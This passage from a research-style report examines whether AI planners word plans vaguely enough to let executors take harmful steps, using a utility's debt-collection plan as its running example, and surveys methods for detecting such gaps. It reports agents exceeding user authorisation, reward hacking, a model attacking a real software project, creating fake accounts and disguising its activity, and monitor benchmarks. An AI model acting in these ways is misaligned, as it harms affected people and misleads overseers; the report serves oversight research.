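Rewarding results can also favour detailed plans, because a vague plan doesn't help an executor that doesn't know what to do. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to write out its reasoning for a frozen executor, which then produced the final program or answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding the planner only for the executor's success raised average accuracy from 46.5 to 64.7 per cent in mathematics and from 50.5 to 52.3 per cent in programming.

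The researchers then based half the reward on the judged quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much it improved the executor's chance of success, so polished reasoning that didn't help the executor earned nothing extra. Accuracy rose further, to 69.2 and 54.9 per cent.

But *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) points out that a capable executor may succeed despite a poor plan, which then gets the credit. The paper's training method therefore measures how much a plan helps both a stronger and a weaker executor. Planners will probably face less pressure to include detail as executors improve, because an executor that already knows how utilities collect debts needs no instructions about disconnection.

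Whether a planner mentions a harmful step may depend on what the executor does by default. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus repeatedly rewrote a smaller model's instructions and kept versions that raised its reward. The rewards were deliberately flawed. In one task, the smaller model earned more by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

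Instructions that often led the smaller model to exploit a flaw usually described the exploit in plain words. Models that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning described them less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had another model delete the descriptions from the instructions, the smaller model exploited the flaws less.

Nobody penalised the instructions for describing bad behaviour openly, and in most runs the researchers asked for exploits. The experiment therefore had outcome pressure without approval pressure. The instructions could also leave out bad behaviour that the executor already showed. In an early version of one task, the smaller model was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did, whatever its instructions. Skipping the criticism earned it more reward, so the optimised instructions didn't have to tell it to do so.

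For the debt plan, this suggests that vagueness is most dangerous when the executor would disconnect people without being told to. If the executor would only send letters by default, the planner has to mention disconnection to get the extra money, and the manager can then reject the plan.

### The limits of MONA

MONA removes the planner's reward for setting up later results, but this can reduce performance. A planner trained this way won't learn strategies that its reviewers fail to understand, whether harmful or good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A reviewer who approved only moves that looked good would probably not have taught it to the program. An electricity company might similarly miss out on a repayment scheme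 that works well but looks odd to the manager.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for 2025 systems, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most cases in which a model exploited its reward.

It may also be hard to build approval that is good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a third environment from the original research, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original data, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never blocked it, and they behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

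Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned predictor. In the best such run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, so it had little opportunity to cheat. The runs were also very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and Heath did not repeat the tests with language models.

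MONA also does not protect against a single misleading description. It removes the reward for writing "appropriate steps" to increase later recovery, but if the manager prefers that phrase to an honest mention of disconnection, the manager's approval still rewards it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained with MONA has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well.

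The executor then receives a loose description and is itself rewarded for recovering money, so it disconnects people as before. To protect the household with the ventilator, the company would also have to get the manager to insist on "no disconnections" and enforce it, or stop rewarding the executor for money recovered by cutting people off.

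## Have AI agents been seen to plan vaguely and then choose harmfully?

An electricity company's planner could gain from writing "appropriate steps", but that doesn't prove that real AI agents behave this way. The debt plan goes wrong as described only if the planner writes a description that leaves disconnection open and the executor then chooses it. Researchers have watched agents act on loose instructions in thousands of runs, but no published study appears to have tested whether planners word their descriptions to keep harmful choices open.

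### What planners write

The direct test would compare a plan that ends in disconnection with one that ends in a visit from a debt adviser. The nearest results are the narrow tests in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment and the senders' omissions in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, but neither experiment had a planner propose future actions to someone who could reject them.

Developers do look for deception in general. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports a score for misleading users among the automated audit results in an alignment assessment of one of its models. A planner that hid disconnection behind the phrase "appropriate steps" would count towards that score, but so would one that invented a source, so the overall score can't show how often plans mislead.

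People who work with agents every day might notice vague plans before researchers do. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They developed a list of ways agents fail users, then used a language model to sort all the posts. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

None of the 23 categories on the list is a plan worded to leave a consequential choice open. Several neighbouring complaints are common:

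| Reported failure | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| Departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreporting what the agent had done | 10.3% |
| Acting outside the intended scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Proposing an unexpected plan, such as a needlessly complicated one | 1.8% |

One user complained that an agent kept planning unnecessary components, such as a new email service when the user already had one. That plan was at least specific enough for the user to object to.

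The missing category is weak evidence that planners don't write this way. Users can report only what they notice, and a plan that omits a harmful choice looks fine when they approve it. If the choice later does damage, they may well describe it as acting outside the task or failing to ask, and the list has categories for both. In a follow-up study by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. The Reddit posts are also a poor guide to frequency, because how often a failure came up in them had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of the 73 users had experienced it.

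### Acting beyond an instruction

There is far more evidence about what agents do when nobody has spelled out the limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a test built from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authority. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has also archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

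For each case, the researchers recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the instruction. They expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. An agent could always finish the job without exceeding its authority, but no access control stopped it from exceeding that authority. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

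In 19.2 per cent of the runs, the agent took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the configurations, but overall it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high (19.1 per cent). Among runs that completed the task, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action, and configurations that completed more tasks did not take unauthorised actions more or less often than the others. A manager who judged the debt plan by the money it brought in would therefore learn little about how the executor got it.

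One run comes close to showing how vague wording can leave room for a harmful choice. The user wanted to know the cause of a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. A person could read "consult a forum" to include posting, but this user had not agreed to publish anything.

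Vague scope is one of 14 pressures in the test. Zhang and colleagues define it as an instruction that gives an outcome but leaves its extent, the objects it covers or the stopping point unclear, which fairly describes "recover what they owe". The figure of 19.2 per cent covers all 14 pressures, so it isn't a rate for vague instructions. Two of the pressures are malicious, such as a forged approval planted by an outsider. In 87 pairs of tasks that matched an ordinary pressure with a malicious one, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressure (23.5 per cent of runs) than under the malicious one (17.6 per cent).

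The prospect of harm did not restrain the agents much. Another 91 pairs differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would cause such damage and in 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

Some of these verdicts depend on what a reader thinks the user authorised. In one task, the user asked an AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator considered the additions unauthorised, while the model that judged the runs accepted them as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs the annotator checked, so such disagreements probably don't change the overall results.

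### The same job in 32 wordings

AuthorizationBench mixes vague instructions with other pressures. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated vagueness by giving agents the same job in different words. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks include deleting old code branches and restarting a server.

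The researchers varied how clearly the instruction expressed the intended action (four levels), how exactly it identified the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same. Each task had 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The agents worked without asking anyone to confirm their actions, and a program compared the state of the system before and after.

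Depending on the configuration, agents changed the wrong object or did something broader than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. Many of the other runs ended without any relevant action. Among the runs in which the agent did act, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent. Agents could make both mistakes at once, so the last two columns below overlap:

| Instruction | Correct and no more | Wrong object | Too broad |
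|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intended action at its clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intended action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

(All figures are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.)

The target mattered most. At the vaguer levels, the instruction used phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, and an agent that acted on one was unlikely to pick the right object. The main mistake was acting instead of asking which object was meant. Agents still acted in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9 per cent when the instruction named the target exactly.

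The warning that a mistake would spread had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones, and they were about equally accurate on both. This gives reason to doubt that an executor will be more careful with a ventilator than with a reminder letter.

The executor's access also affected how often it acted too broadly. On tasks that changed a single object, such as an old file or a support ticket, agents did so in at most 38 per cent of runs. On tasks involving the shared controls of a live system, the rate was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the company's system when it deleted the real database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied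 on them.

UnderSpecBench tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, which are weaker than today's leading models, so its exact rates may already be out of date. AuthorizationBench tested newer models and found a lower rate of overstepping, but the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

In both tests, the loose wording came from the user, not from a planner. When a user writes "delete the old one", the executor has to guess which object the user means. A planner that writes "appropriate steps" and then carries out its own plan doesn't have to guess, and it may already have settled on disconnection. The tests are closer to the case where a separate executor receives an approved description from a planner, because that executor also has only the words to go on. The tests also offered agents no reward for the harsher option, while the debt executor earns more by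 cutting people off.

### Departing from a plan and using its latitude

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examines plans that agents wrote themselves. A model wrote a plan and passed it to an executor running on the same model. The executor chose one action at a time, based on what it had just observed. A program then checked whether the executor had carried out every step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

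The tasks came from four established benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix. The ranges below cover three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B:

| Benchmark | All plans kept | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
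| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The decline with plan length is clear, although some of the figures for the longest plans rest on very few runs. Much of the decline follows from the scoring rule, because the program passes a plan only if it finds every step. An executor with the same 85 per cent chance of carrying out each step would keep to 44 per cent of five-step plans but only 20 per cent of ten-step plans.

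Mind2Web roughly fits this pattern. On ALFWorld, two of the three models did worse on six- and seven-step plans than a constant chance of failure at each step would predict, so something else must have made those plans harder. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, and the agents had a limited number of actions. Running out of actions was a problem in another part of the study, where the software made the agent follow its plan in order. The most elaborate household plans averaged 10 to 13 steps, and agents finished all the steps in only 30 to 41 per cent of tasks.

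The check is also rough. On 100 household runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other about as poorly (0.35). People evidently find it hard to decide whether an agent has followed a plan, even when they have the plan and the full record.

A low score on this test is not evidence that agents exploit vague plans. Suppose the debt plan calls for two reminders and then an offer of instalments. An executor that skips the offer and sells the debt has departed from the plan, and an auditor can prove it from the record. But if the plan calls for two reminders and then "appropriate steps", it allows the executor to sell the debt. The program in the study discards any text that doesn't describe a definite action before it looks for matches, so it might ignore "appropriate steps", and an executor that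 sells the debt could get a perfect score.

Users' complaints often leave it unclear whether an agent broke its plan or did something the plan left open. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one Reddit user as writing, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." This user needs a way to enforce plans if the plan ruled out what the agent did. But if the plan just didn't mention it, enforcement would change nothing, and the user needs a narrower plan.

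### Knowing that an action is harmful

An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives reviewers a reason to be careful with a planner's answer when they ask whether a step in a vague plan would hurt anyone. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, rejected the code.

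Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it questions about the situation.

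After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

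The task was to break into computer systems, and the institute had switched off the usual safeguards, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in debt recovery. The gap between answer and action is still relevant, because a planner could truthfully tell a manager that disconnecting a household with a ventilator would be harmful and then disconnect it anyway.

### Strategy, eagerness, error or guesswork

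Much of what happened in UnderSpecBench was guesswork. Mistakes rose steeply as the target was described more vaguely, and an agent has nothing to gain from deleting the wrong branch of code. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it without checking.

It is a poor explanation for the deleted emails, since a request for suggestions is clear. The agent there seems to have been overeager and gone straight to the next obvious step. Overeagerness also fits the finding that agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped about as often whether or not the action would do direct harm. Agents looking for chances to do harm should have overstepped more often in the harmful versions, and cautious agents less often.

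Sometimes an agent has false information. In four other security incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude real access. An agent in that position could do real damage while believing it was in an exercise.

Plain error is a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. The model often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave for this claim. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which any human programmer who uses such an assistant might have. The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Random mistakes should sometimes favour stopping the attack, but these all favoured continuing it. The researchers call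 this motivated reasoning. It lies somewhere between error and strategy, because a model's mistakes can favour finishing the task without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Other conduct in the same incident looks more deliberate. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving the code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. So it was trying to mislead someone who had to decide whether to accept its work, but it used false identities rather than vague but true statements. The maintainer was also its target, not the overseer who had set the task.

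In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes two researchers who draw different lessons from this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that people asked the systems to hack, and the systems did. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, is more concerned that agents repeatedly took unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful.

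The details give both of them some support. Only 10 of the 122 runs the institute reviewed included actions outside the scope of the test, and some of the instructions were faulty. But in some runs, agents overstepped even though they could have completed the task as intended. Faulty instructions alone can't easily explain those runs, though the agents may have been acting out of eagerness rather than strategy.

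Nobody has shown a planner choosing vague words to hide a harmful step, so the case that plan descriptions are strategically vague currently rests on incentives and related behaviour. In the overdue accounts example, harm could occur without any such strategy if "appropriate steps" is only standard filler and the executor takes the most obvious way to collect the money.

The explanations suggest different fixes. If the executor is guessing, naming the accounts and the permitted steps should help a lot, as naming the target did in UnderSpecBench. If it is overeager, exact wording will help less, since agents that acted on an exactly named target still did something too broad 31.4 per cent of the time. If the planner is leaving out harmful steps on purpose, filling one gap is not enough.

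## How can a reviewer detect a description that keeps harmful choices open?

A manager can close a gap in the debt plan only after somebody notices it. The quickest detection methods check only the wording and take a second to run. Others take more work because they involve determining what the wording would let the executor do, or questioning the planner.

### Looking for vague words

The simplest method is to search the description for words on a list of vague terms. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used 40 such terms that experts had picked out of 15 privacy policies, but noted that a complete list may be impossible to write.

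Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, showed how incomplete this list of 40 vague terms was. They took 4,500 sentences that each contained at least one of the terms and had five people mark the vague words in each. The annotators marked 1,124 different terms. "Appropriate" came up 25 times, compared with 1,575 for "may".

Lists also raise false alarms, because a word can be vague in one sentence and clear in another. In "Users may post to our website", for example, "may" gives permission. A classifier that ignored context found 78 per cent of the vague words, but only 11 per cent of the words it flagged were vague. A classifier that read the surrounding words found 54 per cent of the vague words, and 68 per cent of the words it flagged were vague. Nearly half of the words it missed were nouns such as "information" and "services".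 It might also miss "steps" in the debt plan's "take appropriate steps", even though deleting "appropriate" would leave the executor just as free.

Whole sentences were no easier to classify. People rated 81 sentences as extremely vague, but Lebanoff and Liu's classifier gave none of them that rating and labeled 72 "somewhat clear".

Reported results are better for newer tools. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which clarifies software requirements before translating them into formal logic, detected vague requirements in one dataset with 90.2 per cent precision (the share of flags that are right) and 91.8 per cent recall (the share of vague requirements it finds). But general models can do much worse when simply asked whether a text is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, asked five models, all now old, this question about 1,304 programming tasks, each rewritten in four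 ambiguous ways. Claude 3.5 caught at least 93 per cent of the ambiguous versions in every part of the test, but only about 50 per cent of its flags were right. A model that called every text ambiguous would have scored about the same, because the test had one clear original for each ambiguous version.

Other tools score how specific a sentence is, typically from clues such as numbers and names. "Post the letter at 9 a.m. on 3 March" would score highly. "No disconnections" contains no number or name, although it protects customers far more than the posting time does. No measure of wording can flag the missing sentence about medical equipment either, because it can only assess sentences that are in the plan.

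A text detector can get a little closer to the consequences by comparing how different people would read the same words. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) simulates readers with different levels of expertise and looks for discrepancies between their interpretations. The best of its four small models found 75 per cent of the ambiguities. A tool like this might detect that a manager takes "appropriate" to mean fair while a debt collector takes it to mean effective.

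### Writing out what the plan permits

A more informative test is to have other models carry out the description on paper. For the overdue accounts, the steps would be:

1. Give the approved sentence to several independent models, with the facts the executor will have, and ask each of them for many complete procedures.
2. Run every procedure on the same invented customers, including a household with a ventilator and someone who disputes the bill.
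3. Score the harm each procedure does, using the company's own scale.
4. Compare the spread of harm with the spread of wording.
5. Trace the most harmful procedures back to the phrase or omission that allowed them.

The fourth step is needed because wording is a poor guide to harm. Two procedures might be identical except that one sends customers who don't reply to the support team and the other sends them to the disconnection team. Two others might share almost no wording and both end with a polite letter. If the wording varies a lot but the harm doesn't, the planner has left open things that don't matter much. The manager should ask about the words that changed when a small change in wording produces a large change in harm.

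In *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling*, Matei, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied two Japanese municipalities' policies on diabetic kidney disease. They had GPT-5.1 turn each policy into an executable process 100 times and ran all 100 versions on the same synthetic patients. The versions produced different results, such as how many patients received guidance. The researchers then compared two versions with different results, found the decision where they diverged and traced it to a passage in the policy. One city's policy didn't make clear whether a patient had to meet both the laboratory thresholds and a criterion based on medical bills, or only one of them.

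After a model rewrote the unclear passages, more than 90 per cent of new versions agreed for that city, and 70 per cent for the other. Agreement doesn't prove that the rewriting was faithful. The model made the rule clearer but also changed who qualified, replacing the original policy's kidney-function range of 30 to 60 with a threshold of below 45, taken from a Tokyo guideline.

Matei and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. On their scale, entropy is zero when every version gives the same result and one when all the observed results are equally common. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a similar measure for computer programs. It also describes a stricter rule from an earlier system, which treats any entropy above zero as a sign of ambiguity.

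Entropy can be misleading when one result is much worse than the others. Suppose that out of 100 debt procedures, 80 are mild, ten include workplace calls and ten include disconnection. The entropy is 0.58, which Matei and colleagues would call moderate consistency. If different sampling models produce 98 mild procedures and one of each harsh kind, the entropy falls to 0.10, or very high consistency. The approved sentence and its worst refinement are the same in both cases. The manager should look at the highest harm score as well as the entropy.

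### When the samples all agree

Models can also agree on a reading that the text doesn't require. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested three coding models on tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. In one set of basic Python problems, all ten samples behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

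*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) ran into a related problem when it measured how much a precise specification makes different models agree. It found little effect because the models already shared the usual industry defaults. If the usual default for utilities is to cut off people who don't pay, every sampled debt procedure might include disconnection. Every procedure would then score 100 for harm, and the spread would be zero.

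Using models from different developers should produce more interpretations of a description, but it also adds disagreement that ambiguity didn't cause. In one part of Yang and colleagues' test, programs by different models conflicted in 57 per cent of pairs when the task was ambiguous and 51 per cent when it was clear, so most of the disagreement had some other cause, such as faulty code.

### How many samples are enough?

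If each sample has a probability p of containing a particular refinement, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly three divided by p when p is small.

| Chance that one sample contains the refinement | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples |
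|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |

Richter and Papadakis use the same formula and estimate that 300 samples of each of 378 short programming tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar a task. They consider this too expensive for a company checking thousands of functions. The same check would be cheap for one plan that affects 40,000 households, even if a debt procedure costs several times as much to write.

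However, p measures how often the models doing the sampling would write a refinement, and the executor may choose it far more often. Suppose one procedure in a thousand includes disconnection. A manager who reads 100 samples will probably see none. An executor that compares 10,000 procedures and keeps the one that recovers the most will almost certainly find disconnection, and then choose it every time. The executor could also skip random sampling and start by asking what makes people pay fastest.

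The sampling models should therefore search as well. The manager can tell some of them to find the permitted procedure that recovers the most money, and others to find the one that does the most harm. If any of them finds a harmful procedure that fits the description, that proves the description allows harm. A failed search is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the executor may search more thoroughly or have information that the sampling models lack.

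*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) suggests that models are reasonably good at finding underspecified points in a text and predicting the worst outcome each one permits. The models examined the rules that mobile-network software follows. The researchers then tested two independently built programs and found 60 cases where they behaved differently. In 32 of these, the programs' actions conflicted, for example because one accepted a request that the other rejected. In another 16, they ended up in different internal states, which only a later operation exposed. The worst-case prediction was exactly right in 63 per cent of the validated cases. Some of the other predictions may still have been right about what the text allowed, since both programs could have been built to do something milder.

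### Checking for uneven detail

A reviewer can check whether the planner tends to leave gaps where harm is possible by comparing how precisely it specifies harmless choices with how precisely it specifies harmful ones. Sampling can show that a particular gap is dangerous, but it can't reveal this tendency.

Someone who hasn't read the description should list the choices, because a person who has read it will tend to think of whatever it mentions. Suppose they list twelve choices for the debt plan. Six could hurt a customer, and the other six, such as the letter's typeface, could not. A second person, who doesn't know which choices are harmful, checks the description and finds that it settles five of the harmless choices and one of the harmful ones. If the planner had settled six of the twelve at random, the result would favour harmless choices at least this strongly 4 per cent of the time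 (37 of the 924 possible combinations).

That would justify questioning the planner but not accusing it. The steps that can hurt people tend to come late in a debt campaign, when the steps depend on how customers reply, so an honest planner that knew little about the second week would produce the same pattern.

A reviewer can remove this excuse by repeating the comparison between a debt adviser's visit and disconnection across many plans. Suppose the company gives the planner 40 pairs of tasks that differ only in the final step, and each brief fixes that step, so the planner knows what will happen. In 24 pairs, the planner names the final step in both descriptions or in neither. In 14 pairs it names only the visit, and in two it names only the disconnection. If the type of step made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to two would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time.

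The comparison misses a planner that is equally vague about everything, and it could also miss one that recognises the pairs as a test and behaves better than usual. Counting is still useful because people don't seem to notice uneven disclosure on their own. In Farina and Leccese's experiment, receivers who saw only one of the two numbers were no more suspicious of the missing one.

### Asking the planner to commit

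The manager could ask whether the plan includes disconnection, but has to think of disconnection first. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tested two ways of finding such questions for short programming tasks, each with one open decision. When a model reviewed the requirement, the tests and the finished program for possible departures from what the user wanted, the open decision appeared in four of 30 reviews. It appeared in all 30 when the model reviewed the requirement alone. But the typical review listed seven points, and only about one in six of all the points concerned that decision.

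In Mitsui's method, a model writes two versions of the program that are meant to differ only on a point the description leaves open, then looks for an input on which they give different results. A person sees both results and picks one, which makes it hard to give a vague answer. The method found an input that exposed the planted decision for 92.5 per cent of 40 tasks. After a further check, the recorded choice captured the intended decision for 85 per cent of tasks with one model and 90 per cent with another.

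For the debt plan, the two versions could be identical except that one never disconnects a household on the medical register. The manager can test for this difference by describing a household on the register that has a ventilator, is 95 days overdue and has not answered two reminders, and asking, "Does this household have electricity the next morning?" A customer who pays after the first reminder would be a useless test, since both versions treat that customer alike.

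If the planner answers with a plain "yes", the manager can add that commitment to the approved description, and if it answers with a plain "no", the manager has a reason to reject the plan. A planner that really hasn't decided can say so, name the options and explain what the decision depends on. An answer like "We will act in line with company policy" is true of both versions of the plan, so it leaves the choice open, and the manager should score the plan as if the answer had been "no".

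An evasive answer is also evidence about the planner. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of planners intend to disconnect such households, and that these planners dodge the question 60 per cent of the time while the others dodge it 10 per cent of the time. An evasive answer then raises the chance that the planner intends disconnection from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. A refusal can be evidence in the same way. If training has taught every planner to answer loosely, an evasive answer is much weaker evidence.

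Even a firm answer has limits. A promise about one household covers only that household, and a general rule such as "never disconnect vulnerable customers" leaves the executor to decide who is vulnerable. When Mitsui gave models decisions as written rules, every failure to comply came from the model deciding how widely a rule applied. In one case, a rule silently overrode a different decision. Models that compared the text of the two rules missed the conflict in all five attempts, but rerunning the recorded example exposed it immediately. So the manager should ask about the household with the ventilator again whenever the plan changes. The new answer still doesn't guarantee how the plan will be carried out. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project in situations where it had said that an attack would be harmful.

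### AgentMonBench

The fullest test of whether models can find unstated choices comes from software. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which measures how well a monitoring model spots decisions a user ought to check.

One of its three parts, SpecGAP, starts with 100 software projects, each with a detailed document describing what it should do. The researchers deleted four or five important conditions from each document, 484 in all, and checked that the remaining text still made sense and didn't reveal the deleted conditions. They left the code unchanged, so it still met those conditions. In one example, the deleted sentence explained how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that could reverse the models' ranking.

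The monitor sees the shortened document and the code, but not the deleted sentences. It has to report important behaviour in the code that the document doesn't specify, and write a question for the user about each finding. Two other models compare its findings with the deleted sentences, giving 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Precision is the total divided by the number of findings, and recall is the total divided by the number of deleted conditions. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a monitor reports ten findings for a document with five deletions, and three of them match fully and one partly, its precision is 0.35, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 is 0.47.

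The researchers also tested an aid called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A fixed program that uses no AI model groups pieces of code by behaviour, links related behaviours and shows them beside the matching passages of the document.

| Monitor | F1 without the graph | F1 with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 | 0.392 |
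| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 |

The graph helped seven of the eight monitors, though it barely changed Claude Sonnet 5's score. Extra structure doesn't always help, since an existing tool that maps which parts of the code call one another lowered the scores of seven monitors. Even the best result leaves a lot undetected or mixed in with irrelevant findings. The scoring was also fairly generous, because judges were told to give half a point when they were unsure whether a supported finding deserved it. But every monitor ran with its reasoning off or set to low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

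The other two parts, SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace, cover different failures. In SilentSwap, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each project without causing any existing test to fail. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real conversation between a user and a coding agent, up to just before the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision behind the objection. Longer conversations made this harder. Without the graph, three monitors on average cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest conversations but only 42 per cent of the longest.

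All three parts inspect work that an agent has already done, which gives the monitor a large advantage over someone reviewing a plan. SpecGAP's monitor can find the scoring rule in the code and notice that the document doesn't mention it, while the manager of the electricity company has only the document. An equivalent test for plans would be to delete the sentence about medical equipment from a good debt plan and see whether a reviewer asks for it.

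Sun and colleagues tried a review before execution in a separate demonstration with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The plan told the agent to choose the best settings for a classifier, but didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy itself and explained the choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent, while recall fell from 100 to 33 per cent. With the review, Codex asked first, and the user also chose accuracy. They ran each version only once, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

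### False alarms and honest gaps

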